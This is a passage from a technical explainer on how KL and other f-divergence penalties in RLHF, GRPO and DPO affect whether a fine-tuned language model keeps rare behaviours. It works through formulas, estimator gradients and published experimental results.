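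How large must a reward gap be to push nearly all the probability onto one option? Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, calculate this for what they call strategies, groups of replies that training strengthens or weakens together. If the best strategy has a base probability of p, it will hold all but a fraction ε of the total once the gap divided by β reaches

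reverse KL: ln[(1−p)(1−ε)/(pε)]

forward KL: (1−p)/ε

For p = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, these are 4.7 and 100. For ε = 0.000001, they are 11.6 and 100,000. Huang and colleagues correctly conclude that neither penalty can always prevent concentration, but with rewards between 0 and 1, the more extreme case could occur under forward KL only if β were about 0.00001 or less.

For Jensen–Shannon, solving the two-answer case exactly with their definition of the divergence gives a gap of about 2β, which is smaller than for reverse KL. Their formula, (ln 2)/ε, gives 693 at ε = 0.001, but this is only an upper limit, so it does not show that Jensen–Shannon protects better than forward KL.

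Forward KL also preserves replies that developers want to remove. In the example with wrong answers, the model was still wrong 8.9% of the time under forward KL, compared with 0.04% under reverse KL. The formula contains only the reward and the base probability, so it treats a mistake and a minority opinion alike if raters mark them down equally.

If all the replies that make up a behaviour earn the same reward, the formulas apply directly to their total probability. If the rewards differ, reverse KL mainly preserves the highest-scoring replies. Suppose the rare answer has two phrasings, each with a base probability of 5%, and one scores 0.5 while the other scores 1. At β = 0.1, the tuned model gives the answer a total probability of 5.3%, nearly all of it in the higher-scoring phrasing.

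### When the reward favours the rare answer

A high enough reward can make a rare reply as likely as a common one. Under reverse KL, this happens when the rare reply's extra reward equals β times the log of the ratio of the common reply's base probability to the rare one's. In the 90/10 example with β = 0.1, the rare reply needs 0.22 more reward than the common one under reverse KL and 0.16 more under forward KL.

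GX-Chen and colleagues checked the reverse KL condition with a simulated vocabulary of 100 tokens. One high-reward token had a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of about −4.05 under the base model. Another had a reward of 1 and a log probability of about −5.95. The formula predicts that the preference switches from the first token to the second when β falls below 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13, and the trained distribution did switch between 0.15 and 0.10. A weaker penalty can help a rare reply when the reward favours it, although it harms every reply that the reward disfavours.

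### Why some penalties delete answers completely

The optimum can contain exact zeros only if the slope of f stays finite as u approaches zero. When an answer has nearly vanished, moving its remaining probability to the surviving answer raises the average reward in proportion to the gap g. It also raises the penalty, at a rate of β times the difference between the slope of f for the surviving answer and its slope near zero. If the slope near zero is infinitely steep, the penalty starts to rise faster than the reward before the answer disappears, however large the gap. If the slope is finite, a large enough gap removes the answer entirely.

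The slope of chi-squared is 2(u − 1), which is −2 at u = 0. In the 90/10 example, this leads to deletion once the gap reaches 2β/0.9, or about 0.22 at β = 0.1. A gap of 0.5 is more than twice that threshold, so it leads to deletion.

Reverse KL puts only a finite penalty on deleting an output, but the optimum still keeps some probability on it because the slope of the penalty, ln u + 1, has no lower limit. That probability can be too small to matter, since the logarithm falls so slowly that the slope is only about −50 when u is 10⁻²².

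In one family of generators, the main term is u raised to a power t. Forward KL is the limit as t approaches 0, reverse KL is the limit as t approaches 1, and t = 2 gives half of chi-squared. When the gap g is much larger than β, the fraction of its pretrained probability that an answer keeps shrinks in proportion to β/g at t = 0 and to (β/g)² at t = ½. At t = 1 it shrinks exponentially, and above 1 it reaches zero at a finite gap. Reverse KL thus has the largest t in the family that never reduces an answer's probability to zero.

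Latham and Moharrami call this power α, as do Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*. This α equals one minus the α of Wang and colleagues. Brekelmans and colleagues also swap the names "forward" and "reverse". They mention sparse solutions, in which many options have zero probability, as an important motivation for penalties from this family. Exact zeros may be useful when most options are bad, but they are the worst outcome for rare behaviours that the reward undervalues.

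Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. When it is the regularizer and there are only two answers, the optimal model matches the base model if the score gap between them is below β, and gives the lower-scoring answer zero probability if the gap is above β.

Developers can also combine generators. Wu, Shi and colleagues list a mixture of chi-squared and reverse KL, u ln u + (u − 1)². The logarithm makes the slope at zero infinite again, and in the example the mixture leaves the rare answer with 0.6% at β = 0.1. That is eight times what reverse KL alone leaves, but the comparison is misleading because the mixture penalizes more strongly at the same β.

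### Equal β is not equal strength

Near the base model, every smooth f-divergence has the same shape. When u is close to 1,

f(u) ≈ f′(1)(u − 1) + ½ f″(1)(u − 1)²

The first term averages to zero over the base model's replies, since both sets of probabilities sum to one. This leaves

D_f ≈ ½ f″(1) Σ (π − π_ref)² / π_ref

To second order, the divergences therefore differ only by the factor f″(1), the curvature of the generator at u = 1. This factor is 1 for both directions of KL and for the α family, ½ for Jensen–Shannon, 2 for chi-squared and 3 for the mixture.

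A penalty with half the curvature needs twice the β to resist small changes equally strongly. Matching Jensen–Shannon to KL therefore means raising its β from 0.1 to 0.2, and the rare answer then keeps 0.45% instead of 0.036%. With this change, Jensen–Shannon goes from preserving half as much as reverse KL to preserving six times as much. Matching lowers the mixture's β to 0.033, which reduces the rare answer from 0.6% to 0.00003%. Chi-squared still gives zero at its matched β of 0.05.

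With the halved Jensen–Shannon generator that Huang and colleagues use, β = 0.1 would leave the rare answer with only 0.00024%.

If the reward gap is much smaller than β, matching removes nearly all the differences between the regularizers. With a gap of 0.01, the rare answer keeps a probability between 9.10% and 9.17% under reverse KL, forward KL, matched Jensen–Shannon and matched chi-squared. This result for the optimum parallels Zucchet and Linderman's result that the gradients of forward and reverse KL agree when the distributions are close.

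Curvature matching equalises only the response to small changes. A developer who wants to keep more of one disfavoured answer could raise β under reverse KL instead of switching to forward KL. At β = 0.268, reverse KL leaves the rare answer with 1.7%, the same as forward KL at β = 0.1. With only two answers and a single reward gap, changing β can produce any result that changing the KL direction can.

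The two regularizers give different results when each uses a single β for prompts with different reward gaps. The table shows the final probability of an answer that started at 10%, with the two β values chosen so that the results match at a gap of 0.5.

| Reward gap | Reverse KL, β = 0.268 | Forward KL, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.1% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.92% |
| 2 | 0.006% | 0.48% |

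When reverse KL uses a larger β than forward KL, it can keep more of the mildly disfavoured answers, while forward KL keeps more of the strongly disfavoured ones. Reverse KL could therefore preserve more hedging if raters only slightly prefer confident answers to hedged ones. A comparison at equal β would miss this, because forward KL then keeps more of the lower-scoring answer at every gap in the table.

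### The gradient of a forward KL penalty

With a reverse KL penalty, each training step follows the gradient of the reverse KL divergence to the target, but a forward KL penalty has no equivalent property.

GX-Chen and colleagues' proof compares how the penalised reward and a forward KL change with π(y). The derivative of the reward minus a forward KL penalty is R(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y), up to a constant shared by all replies. Reducing the forward KL from a fixed distribution h has the derivative h(y)/π(y). If the two are to match, up to scale,

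h(y) = β π_ref(y) + π(y)(R(y) − c)

for some constant c. The right-hand side changes as π changes, so h is not a fixed distribution unless all rewards are equal.

Some mass-covering behaviour nevertheless remains. Substituting the forward KL solution G back into the objective shows that any other distribution π falls short of the best value by

β Σ π_ref(y) [π(y)/G(y) − 1 − ln(π(y)/G(y))]

This quantity is a different measure of distance from the target, and it grows without limit as the probability of any reply approaches zero. With β = 0.1, if the rare answer falls from its optimal probability to one in a million, the objective drops by 0.087 under forward KL and by 0.000075 under reverse KL.

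The forward KL target can still be narrow. GX-Chen and colleagues warn in their summary of the work that it may not be mass-covering. In the example, the common answer holds 99.8% of the probability at β = 0.01, although the rare answer is still far easier to find than it would be under reverse KL.

### Why training may miss the optimum

These results assume that a model can set its probabilities for each prompt independently, which shared weights may prevent. They also do not show what happens to behaviours that the training prompts never elicit, whichever direction of KL is used.

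Even on the training prompts, the objective can be nearly flat around its optimum. If two answers earn the same reward and the base model splits them 90/10, the reverse-KL objective is highest when the tuned model keeps that split. But at β = 0.001, deleting the rarer answer lowers the objective by only about 0.0001, and random variation in the sampled replies could easily outweigh this difference. This may be why GX-Chen and colleagues' models stopped producing one of two equally rewarded numbers when the target contained both. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward a single outcome to maximising average reward itself. On that account, a KL penalty only opposes the pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully.

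Real training runs also differ from what the formulas predict. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both divergences from the base model while varying the strength of a reverse KL penalty. A larger β sharply reduced the reverse KL, but the forward KL fell much more slowly and remained disproportionately large. In the exact solution to the two-answer example, the forward KL falls faster than the reverse KL. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 reduces the forward KL about fortyfold, from 0.395 to 0.0099 nats, and the reverse KL about twelvefold, from 0.101 to 0.0086. The example is very simple, but the contrast suggests that the training runs had lost more of the base model's replies than their objective required.

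## What a training run computes in practice

Computing a KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible reply, and a language model can produce far too many for that. Training runs estimate the penalty from a sample of replies, then update the model with the gradient of a loss built on that estimate. Both steps affect which behaviours the penalty can protect, and the gradient step can replace one direction of KL with the other.

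### Estimating the penalty

Reverse KL averages over the tuned model's replies, which reinforcement learning already has to generate for scoring. The only extra computation is running the base model over the same text to get its probabilities. Forward KL averages over the base model's replies, so developers need a second set. Since the base model never changes, they can generate that set once, before training.

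Three estimators of reverse KL are in common use, and all go back to a blog post by John Schulman. Each gives a value for a single reply or token that the tuned model generated. The table applies them to the 90/10 example after the rare answer has fallen to 0.1%, when the true reverse KL is 0.100 nats.

| Estimator | Formula | Value if the common answer is drawn | Value if the rare answer is drawn | Average |
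|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | ln(π/π_ref) | 0.104 | −4.6 | 0.100 |
| k2 | ½ [ln(π/π_ref)]² | 0.0054 | 10.6 | 0.016 |
| k3 | π_ref/π − 1 + ln(π/π_ref) | 0.0053 | 94 | 0.100 |

On average, k1 and k3 equal the true KL divergence. k2 is accurate only when the two models are close, and in the 90/10 example it is too low by a factor of six. Developers often prefer k3 because it is usually less noisy than k1, and *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) confirmed this in simulations with 100 possible outcomes. In the 90/10 example, however, k3 is noisier. A single k3 value has a standard deviation of 3.0, against 0.15 for k1, because k3 jumps to 94 whenever the rare answer appears. k3 is therefore very noisy when the tuned model has almost stopped doing something that the base model does fairly often.

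Lambert notes that developers also watch these estimates during training, and that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. The first RLHF work on language models adjusted β by up to 2% per step to keep the KL near a target. Both methods track reverse KL, which barely changes as a rare answer disappears, so neither would show that the model had lost it.

### When the gradient belongs to the other direction

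An estimator's average depends on the tuned model's probabilities, which determine both the estimator's value for each reply and how often each reply appears. If a developer puts the estimator into the loss and differentiates it with standard software, the gradient accounts only for the change in the values. Tang and Munos worked out how this affects each estimator.

Differentiating k1 gives ∇ ln π, the direction that makes the sampled reply more likely. Its average over the model's own replies is zero because the probabilities sum to one, so the penalty adds noise and does not restrain the model. In simulations that used only this gradient, the KL grew over time.

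Differentiating k2 gives ln(π/π_ref) ∇ ln π, whose average is exactly the gradient of reverse KL, even though the average of k2 itself does not equal reverse KL.

Differentiating k3 gives (1 − π_ref/π) ∇ ln π. The first part averages to zero, which leaves

−Σ π(y) [π_ref(y)/π(y)] ∇ ln π(y) = −Σ π_ref(y) ∇ ln π(y)

This is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), or forward KL. (Tang and Munos call it "reverse KL" because they name the directions the other way round.) This gradient comes entirely from the term π_ref/π − 1, which is in the formula only to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any number λ leaves the average value of k3 unchanged but multiplies the strength of the penalty by λ.

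GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method from DeepSeek, uses k3 in its loss. It samples several replies to each prompt and scores each one relative to the others. Tang and Munos also list two widely used training libraries, TRL and Open Instruct, among the projects the problem might affect. Many runs described as using a reverse KL penalty may therefore have used something closer to forward KL. In the earlier example with a reward gap of 0.5 and β = 0.1, the forward KL optimum would leave the rare answer with 1.7%, compared with 0.075% under reverse KL. In Tang and Munos's simulations, training with k3 approached the forward KL optimum as the number of samples grew.

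For a rare behaviour, though, this version of forward KL is much less reliable than one computed from the base model's replies. When the tuned model gives the rare answer 0.1% of the time, almost all of the corrective gradient comes from the one reply in a thousand that contains it, and that reply has a weight of −99. Only 6% of batches of 64 would include the answer. If the base model supplied the replies, 99.9% of batches would include it, and each reply containing it would have a weight of −1. The two methods give the same correction on average, but k3 applies it in rare, very large steps. A recipe that caps the size of each update would shrink those steps.

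GRPO applies k3 to each token separately. At every point in a reply, the gradient pulls the tuned model's next-token probabilities toward covering those of the base model, but the text up to that point comes from the tuned model. Tang and Munos show that this is not the gradient of any divergence between whole replies. It can protect the first word of a rare answer, but it protects the rest only when the tuned model has written that first word.

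Token-level losses also give only part of the reverse KL gradient. An early token changes which tokens follow, so its full gradient should include the log ratios of all later tokens.

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001, and k3 gave about the same trade-off between reward and KL as the correct gradient. They attribute this to the model staying close to its base, where the two directions of KL nearly coincide. They then distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into an 8-billion-parameter one, starting from a much larger divergence. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while k3 made little progress. They measured only reverse KL, so part of that gap may arise because k3 minimises something else. They did not test whether rare answers survived in either experiment.

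Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, reached a related conclusion by a different route. They show that k3 is an estimator of the unnormalised KL, a version of the divergence for quantities that need not sum to one:

UKL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π ln(π/π_ref) + Σ (π_ref − π)

For proper probability distributions the second sum is zero, so the value equals ordinary reverse KL. They criticize GRPO for omitting a correction weight from its KL term. GRPO generates a batch of replies with one copy of the model, π_old, and may then update the model several times on that batch. Estimating the current model's KL from those replies requires multiplying each k3 value by w = π/π_old, which corrects for how much more or less likely the reply has become.

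Adding the weight also fixes the problem that Tang and Munos describe. Immediately after sampling, w equals 1, but its gradient is ∇ ln π. Differentiating w · k3 at that point gives

[k3 + 1 − π_ref/π] ∇ ln π = ln(π/π_ref) ∇ ln π

which is the reverse KL gradient. The corrected loss therefore does what its designers intended, but at the same β its optimum preserves less of a disfavoured answer than the uncorrected one. Anyone comparing "GRPO with reverse KL" to "GRPO with forward KL" has to check the code first, because the two may be nearly the same.

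### Penalties in the reward

A developer can subtract the penalty from each reply's reward instead of putting it in the loss, as is common with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the method behind much early RLHF. The algorithm multiplies each reward by ∇ ln π, so subtracting k1 from the reward produces the correct reverse KL gradient, even though k1 has no average effect in the loss. The algorithm also credits rewards to earlier tokens, which supplies the part of the gradient that token-level losses leave out.

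The same approach works badly for other divergences. Wang and colleagues found PPO unstable with forward KL or Jensen–Shannon in the reward. PPO trains a value function to predict the reward a reply will earn, and they attribute the instability to penalties that are too large and variable for it to learn. In the 90/10 example, when the tuned model produces the rare answer, the reverse KL term is −4.6, the Jensen–Shannon term is 64 and the forward KL term, (π_ref/π) ln(π_ref/π), is 460. At β = 0.1, forward KL subtracts 46 from that reply's reward, although ordinary rewards in this setting differ by less than 1.

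The signs suggest a second cause. Reverse KL gives the rare answer a bonus, which makes it more likely. Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon give it a large penalty because it has become too rare, but PPO makes any reply with a low reward less likely, so the answer becomes rarer still. The penalty's average value is correct, but it lowers the rare answer's probability when it is meant to raise it.

Wang and colleagues moved the penalty from the reward into a separate term of the loss and differentiated it directly. The forward KL term then falls as the rare answer becomes more likely, so gradient descent on that term raises the answer's probability. They compared the two placements by training GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with four values of β from 0.01 to 0.3. For forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and the α family, putting the penalty in the loss achieved a better trade-off between reward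 and divergence. An experiment that finds forward KL unstable when the penalty is in the reward is therefore weak evidence against forward KL as an objective.

### Behaviours that the samples miss

A forward KL penalty computed from the base model's replies avoids these problems, but it can protect only what appears in those replies. If the base model shows some behaviour once in a thousand replies to a prompt, there is about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) that none of 100 replies will show it. About 3,000 replies are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

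Repeated training on the same 100 replies would tend to remove a behaviour missing from them, because the estimated forward KL is lowest when the model gives no probability to anything outside the set. In the one case in ten where the behaviour does appear, it makes up at least 1% of the set, ten times its true probability. These errors average out if developers draw new replies throughout training, but not if they store one small set at the start for rehearsal.

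This is less serious for behaviours that recur across prompts. Suppose a model hedges in one reply out of a thousand, whatever the question. A sample of 100 replies to each of 1,000 prompts would contain about 100 hedged replies, which may be enough to preserve the habit. Knowledge of an obscure fact usually matters for only one or a few questions, so other prompts provide no further examples of it.

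Computing the penalty over the full vocabulary removes part of the problem. At each position both models assign a probability to every next token, and Tang and Munos note that developers can sum over all of them exactly. After the words "the author was", the sum includes both the rare name and the common one, whichever the model writes next. But a sampled reply still has to reach that point, and the penalty for losing a one-in-a-thousand token remains tiny.

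### Behaviours that the prompts miss

Both directions of KL are also averaged only over the training prompts, which were 7,500 mathematics problems in Tang and Munos's reward experiment. A penalty computed on those problems has no term for medical advice or political opinions, so even a very large β would protect the model's answers there only indirectly. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so a penalty that blocks a change on mathematics may also prevent it elsewhere, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

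Training on narrow prompts can change a model's behaviour on other tasks. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model to complete tasks in a computer terminal. Its accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition, with access to the terminal, rose from 72% to 93%, partly because it had learned to use the terminal for geometry. This transfer was helpful, but unwanted changes could spread in the same way. The tests did not cover rare facts, hedging or opinions.

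Developers can compute the penalty on additional prompts, since neither direction of KL requires a reward. For questions about obscure facts or contested issues, which prompts they choose may matter more than which direction of KL they use.

### Recent recipes without a KL penalty

Developers have left out the KL penalty for several reasons. In *GLM-5* (2026), the model's technical report, the developers describe removing the KL term from GRPO "to accelerate RL improvement". Lambert reports that the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference model. Ivison and colleagues left the penalty out of TMax because it lowered the reward, even though it made training collapses, in which the reward falls, less severe. This result does not show that the penalty preserved any particular behaviour.

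One reason for the change is that the reward now comes from automatic checks, which Lambert argues are much harder to exploit than a model that predicts human preferences. This weakens the original case for the penalty. But when Ivison and colleagues used another model to review their 14,601 tasks, it flagged 76% as having tests too weak to confirm that the task was complete. Repairing the tasks raised the trained model's score on one terminal benchmark from 59.8% to 65.6%. Better tests can help prevent exploitation of the reward, which was one reason developers used the KL penalty, but they do nothing to preserve rare behaviours.

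The other reason is that long tasks cause a different kind of drift. Developers save time by generating replies with specialised inference software, often using a copy of the model that is a few updates old. The training software then calculates slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Lambert says this mismatch causes more trouble than distance from the starting model in tasks with 20 or more turns. In TMax, instability increased beyond 10 turns and was absent below 5. Runs often collapsed after 300 steps, and the remedies included more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, larger groups of replies and more reliable infrastructure.

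Newer constraints address this mismatch directly. GLM-5 uses IcePop, which compares each token's probability under the training and inference software and ignores the token if the ratio is below ½ or above 2. TMax uses DPPO (Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization), which ignores tokens whose probability has shifted by more than 0.1 in absolute terms.

These constraints do little to protect rare behaviours. A token that starts at 5% can fall to zero without crossing TMax's threshold, because its probability has shifted by only 0.05. IcePop uses a ratio, so it responds to rare tokens, but it compares two calculations of a token's probability under the same version of the model and does not measure how far training has moved that model. GLM-5 also uses PPO-style clipping, which removes the incentive to reduce a token's probability by more than 20% in one round. Even if clipping strictly limited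 each round's reduction to 20%, a token's probability could fall a thousandfold in 31 rounds.

The same accumulation happens when developers keep a penalty but regularly replace the reference model with the current one. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes this design in Kimi K1.5 and K2, whose objectives contain a log ratio to a recent version of the model. Lambert's description of K2 as having no KL penalty is still accurate in the sense that nothing ties the model to a fixed starting point. With a reverse KL penalty and perfect training in each round, the rewards add up in the exponent, so T rounds give the same result as one round with β divided by T. In the 90/10 example with a reward gap of 0.5, one round at β = 1 leaves the rare answer with a probability of 6.3%. Ten rounds leave it with 0.075%, the same as a single round at β = 0.1.

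GLM-5's developers found that training in successive stages eroded earlier skills, so they added a final stage to recover them. This stage uses checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers and draws prompts from those teachers' training sets. The model generates one reply per prompt, and the loss uses the log ratio of the teacher's probability to the model's for each token. This is a token-level reverse KL toward the earlier checkpoints. It can restore skills that those prompts exercise, but it gives little signal about answers that the model has almost stopped producing.

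## Preference-optimization experiments with different divergences

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on a fixed set of comparisons, whereas reinforcement learning needs new replies from the tuned model throughout training. Each comparison pairs a reply that a rater preferred with one the rater rejected for the same prompt. Changing the penalty's divergence takes a one-line edit to the DPO loss, so researchers have tried many alternatives.

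### From a penalty to a loss on pairs

DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, in which the probability that a rater prefers reply y_w to reply y_l is

σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

A reward gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Ordinary RLHF first fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model against it. DPO combines these steps by rearranging the exact solution for a reverse KL penalty to give the reward:

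r(y) = β ln u(y) + β ln Z, where u(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y)

Computing Z would mean summing over every possible reply. But Z is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference between their rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry model and taking the negative logarithm gives a loss that needs no reward model and no sampling:

−ln σ(β ln u(y_w) − β ln u(y_l))

Wang and colleagues extended this to other divergences. For a general f-divergence, the exact solution gives r(y) = β f′(u(y)) + λ, and the constant λ cancels just as Z does. The resulting f-DPO loss is

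−ln σ(β f′(u(y_w)) − β f′(u(y_l)))

The cancellation works only if the optimum gives every reply nonzero probability. Where the optimal probability is zero, the constraint that probabilities cannot be negative adds a term to the formula for the reward. That term varies from reply to reply, so it does not cancel. This rules out chi-squared, whose slope is finite at u = 0 and whose optimum can give some replies zero probability. Total variation also fails, because its slope is −½ for u below 1 and ½ for u above 1. The implied reward gap between two replies could therefore only be −β, 0 or β, and the gradient would be zero almost everywhere.

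### Diversity on the Anthropic HH dataset

The best-known results come from Wang and colleagues' 2023 experiment with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. They trained it with f-DPO on Anthropic HH, a dataset of human comparisons of replies for helpfulness and harmlessness, and sampled 25 replies to each test prompt. In the table, accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model ranks the preferred reply higher, and distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences in the samples divided by the total number of two-word sequences.

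| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Forward KL's result is close to that of a model that had learned nothing, which would score about 50% and keep all of its original diversity. It therefore may not support Wang and colleagues' interpretation of the results as a trade-off between alignment and diversity that developers can adjust by choosing a divergence. All six accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that the test used 256 pairs. If so, forward KL ranked 139 of them correctly, which random guessing would match or beat about 9% of the time, and reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon differed by a single pair.

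There are some reasons to expect weak learning with the forward KL loss. Its slope is −1/u, so the reward gap is β(1/u(y_l) − 1/u(y_w)). With β = 0.1 and the rejected reply at its starting probability, making the preferred reply more likely can't raise the predicted preference above 52.5%. Any further gain requires making the rejected reply less likely. The gradients can also become very uneven. If each token in a 100-token preferred reply becomes 7% less likely, the whole reply becomes about a thousand times less likely, and its gradient can be a thousand times the usual size. A few such pairs could dominate training.

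The diversity scores also depend heavily on sampling temperature. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.4 increased distinct-2 for the reverse KL model from 0.151 to 0.657, a far larger change than switching divergences produced. Distinct-2 rises whenever the wording becomes more varied, even if the text is nonsense.

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, repeated the comparison and included the base model, which is missing from Wang and colleagues' table. They used the same model size and dataset, and GPT-4 judged each reply against the dataset's preferred reply and against the base model's reply. Distinct-1 is the single-word version of distinct-2.

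| Model | Wins against preferred reply | Wins against base model | Entropy | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.5% | – | 3.508 | 0.375 |
| Reverse KL (DPO) | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.801 | 0.336 |
| α = 0.1 | 47.5% | 64.0% | 3.125 | 0.332 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 52.0% | 70.0% | 2.723 | 0.299 |
| Forward KL | 34.5% | 55.5% | 3.354 | 0.338 |

Forward KL barely improved on the base model. It lost about a fifth as much entropy as DPO, but nearly as much diversity as measured by distinct-1. This supports the view that much of forward KL's apparent diversity comes from the model having learned little. The evidence for preserving diversity is strongest for the α = 0.1 penalty. It lost about half as much entropy as DPO, and its win rate was nearly as high against the preferred replies but 7.5 points lower against the base model. The win rates are all multiples of half a point, which would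 fit about 200 comparisons each and a sampling error of three or four points.

A fair test would train models with each divergence at several values of β, then compare the diversity of models with the same reward or win rate. Kim and colleagues used the same β for every method, but the exact solutions show that different divergences do not regularize equally strongly at the same β. Wang and colleagues' table gives one result per divergence, and the results are not matched on accuracy.

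Their IMDB film-review experiment with GPT-2-large comes somewhat closer. They scored the reviews with a sentiment classifier and plotted reward against entropy. Forward KL had the highest entropy, reverse KL the lowest, and Jensen–Shannon fell between them. But their summary ranks the divergences by entropy without holding reward fixed. In the same experiment, f-DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at a given distance from the base model, even though PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores.

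Accuracy on pairs is also an imperfect measure of quality. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judges answers to open-ended questions, the Jensen–Shannon model beat the reverse KL model despite slightly lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues also tested calibration on HH, which is more relevant to hedging than to diversity.

### Varying the fit instead of the penalty

Go and colleagues kept the target distribution fixed and varied the divergence that training minimised. In their sentiment task, the target was the base model's probability for a text multiplied by the tenth power of a classifier's positivity score. This is the optimum for a reverse KL penalty with β = 0.1 when the reward is the logarithm of that score. So even the run that minimised forward KL was fitted to a target defined by a reverse KL penalty. If that target gives an answer almost no probability, an accurate forward KL fit will too.

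With a 117-million-parameter GPT-2, the reverse KL fit produced the most positive text but had the lowest entropy and moved furthest from the base model. It came closest to the target in reverse KL but did poorly on the other three divergences measured. Fits that minimised forward KL, total variation or Jensen–Shannon improved on all four, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall. The ordering held up to 1.5 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

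Go and colleagues also trained models to include a chosen word, such as "amusing", which appears in about 6 in 100,000 of the base model's texts, or "Wikileaks", which appears in about 8 in a million. Forward KL produced the worst fit on this task, even when they measured the fit in forward KL, so it does not always give the best coverage. They could not sample from the target and had to reweight the tuned model's samples, which makes forward KL as noisy here as in approximate inference. The model trained with reverse KL had lower entropy, but its sentences were not significantly less diverse.

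To check whether limited capacity explained the differences, one experiment used a target the model could match exactly. Forward KL still lagged. The reverse KL model's entropy dropped sharply early in training, then recovered as the model covered the rest of the target. This supports the earlier conclusion that a flexible model can regain modes it has lost, but a developer who stopped training during the drop would get a model that covers only part of the target.

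Han, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *f-PO*, apply the same idea to preference pairs. Each label becomes a distribution over two outcomes, with probability 1 − ε that the preferred reply wins and ε that the other one does. Training then minimises a divergence between this label and the model's predicted preference. Forward KL gives the DPO loss as ε approaches zero. DPO therefore corresponds to a reverse KL penalty toward the base model but a forward KL fit to the labels. (Han and colleagues use the two names the other way round.)

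The direction of this fit affects how a model handles disagreement among raters. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer one reply and 30% prefer the other. The forward KL loss is lowest when the model predicts 70%. The reverse KL loss is lowest when

ln[q/(1−q)] = (2 × 0.7 − 1) ln[(1−ε)/ε]

where q is the predicted preference for the majority's choice. With ε = 0.001, q is 94%. A reverse KL fit to the labels can therefore turn a moderate majority into near-unanimity before the penalty toward the base model has any effect.

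In Kim and colleagues' results, the two fits performed almost equally well. Their reverse KL version of f-PO won 49.5% of comparisons with the preferred replies and 70.5% with the base model, while DPO won 48.5% and 71.5%. The reverse KL version had an entropy of 2.32, compared with 2.80 for DPO and 3.51 for the base model. This is better evidence of mode-seeking than the HH results for forward KL penalties, because weak learning cannot explain a difference in entropy between almost equally good models.

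The quality advantage that Han and colleagues report is less certain. On HH, their best version, with α = 0.1, beat the base model 80.5% of the time, against 58.0% for DPO, but they took the DPO figure from an earlier paper. When Kim and colleagues trained both methods, the gap was smaller, with 75.5% for Han and colleagues' method and 71.5% for DPO. On larger models, including Llama-3-8B, Han and colleagues used a variant that drops π_ref from the loss, so those results can't be used to compare penalties toward the base model. They also don't include a measure of diversity.

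A loss can also improve diversity without changing the target. Kim and colleagues' own method has the same optimum as DPO but weights the training pairs differently. Its win rate against the preferred replies was 57.0% and its entropy was 3.01, both higher than DPO's. Two trained models may therefore differ in diversity because training proceeded differently, even when their exact solutions are identical.

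### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, used the chi-squared divergence to address overoptimization rather than diversity. In overoptimization, a model gets worse as it optimises a reward learned from a fixed dataset. The reward is unreliable for replies unlike those in the data, and the model tends to move toward such replies. They argue that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent this.

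They measure the risk with a coverage coefficient, the tuned model's average of π/π_ref. When this is large, the model often gives replies that the base model, and therefore the data, rarely produced. The coefficient is exactly one plus the chi-squared divergence:

Σ π²/π_ref = 1 + Σ (π − π_ref)²/π_ref

When the nonsense string rises from 0.1% to 50%, chi-squared is about 249, compared with 2.8 nats for reverse KL. Deleting the rare answer in the 90/10 example gives a chi-squared of only 0.11. Chi-squared is therefore far better at preventing additions than at preserving what the base model already does.

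Since pure chi-squared does not give a usable DPO loss, Huang and colleagues add a reverse KL term. The generator becomes u ln u + ½(u − 1)², and the resulting loss differs from DPO only in replacing ln u with u + ln u. They prove that how much data this method needs to match a given model depends on how well the data cover that model's replies. For DPO, it can depend on coverage of every model that training might produce. They also prove that adding an SFT term to DPO, a common remedy, does not give the same guarantee.

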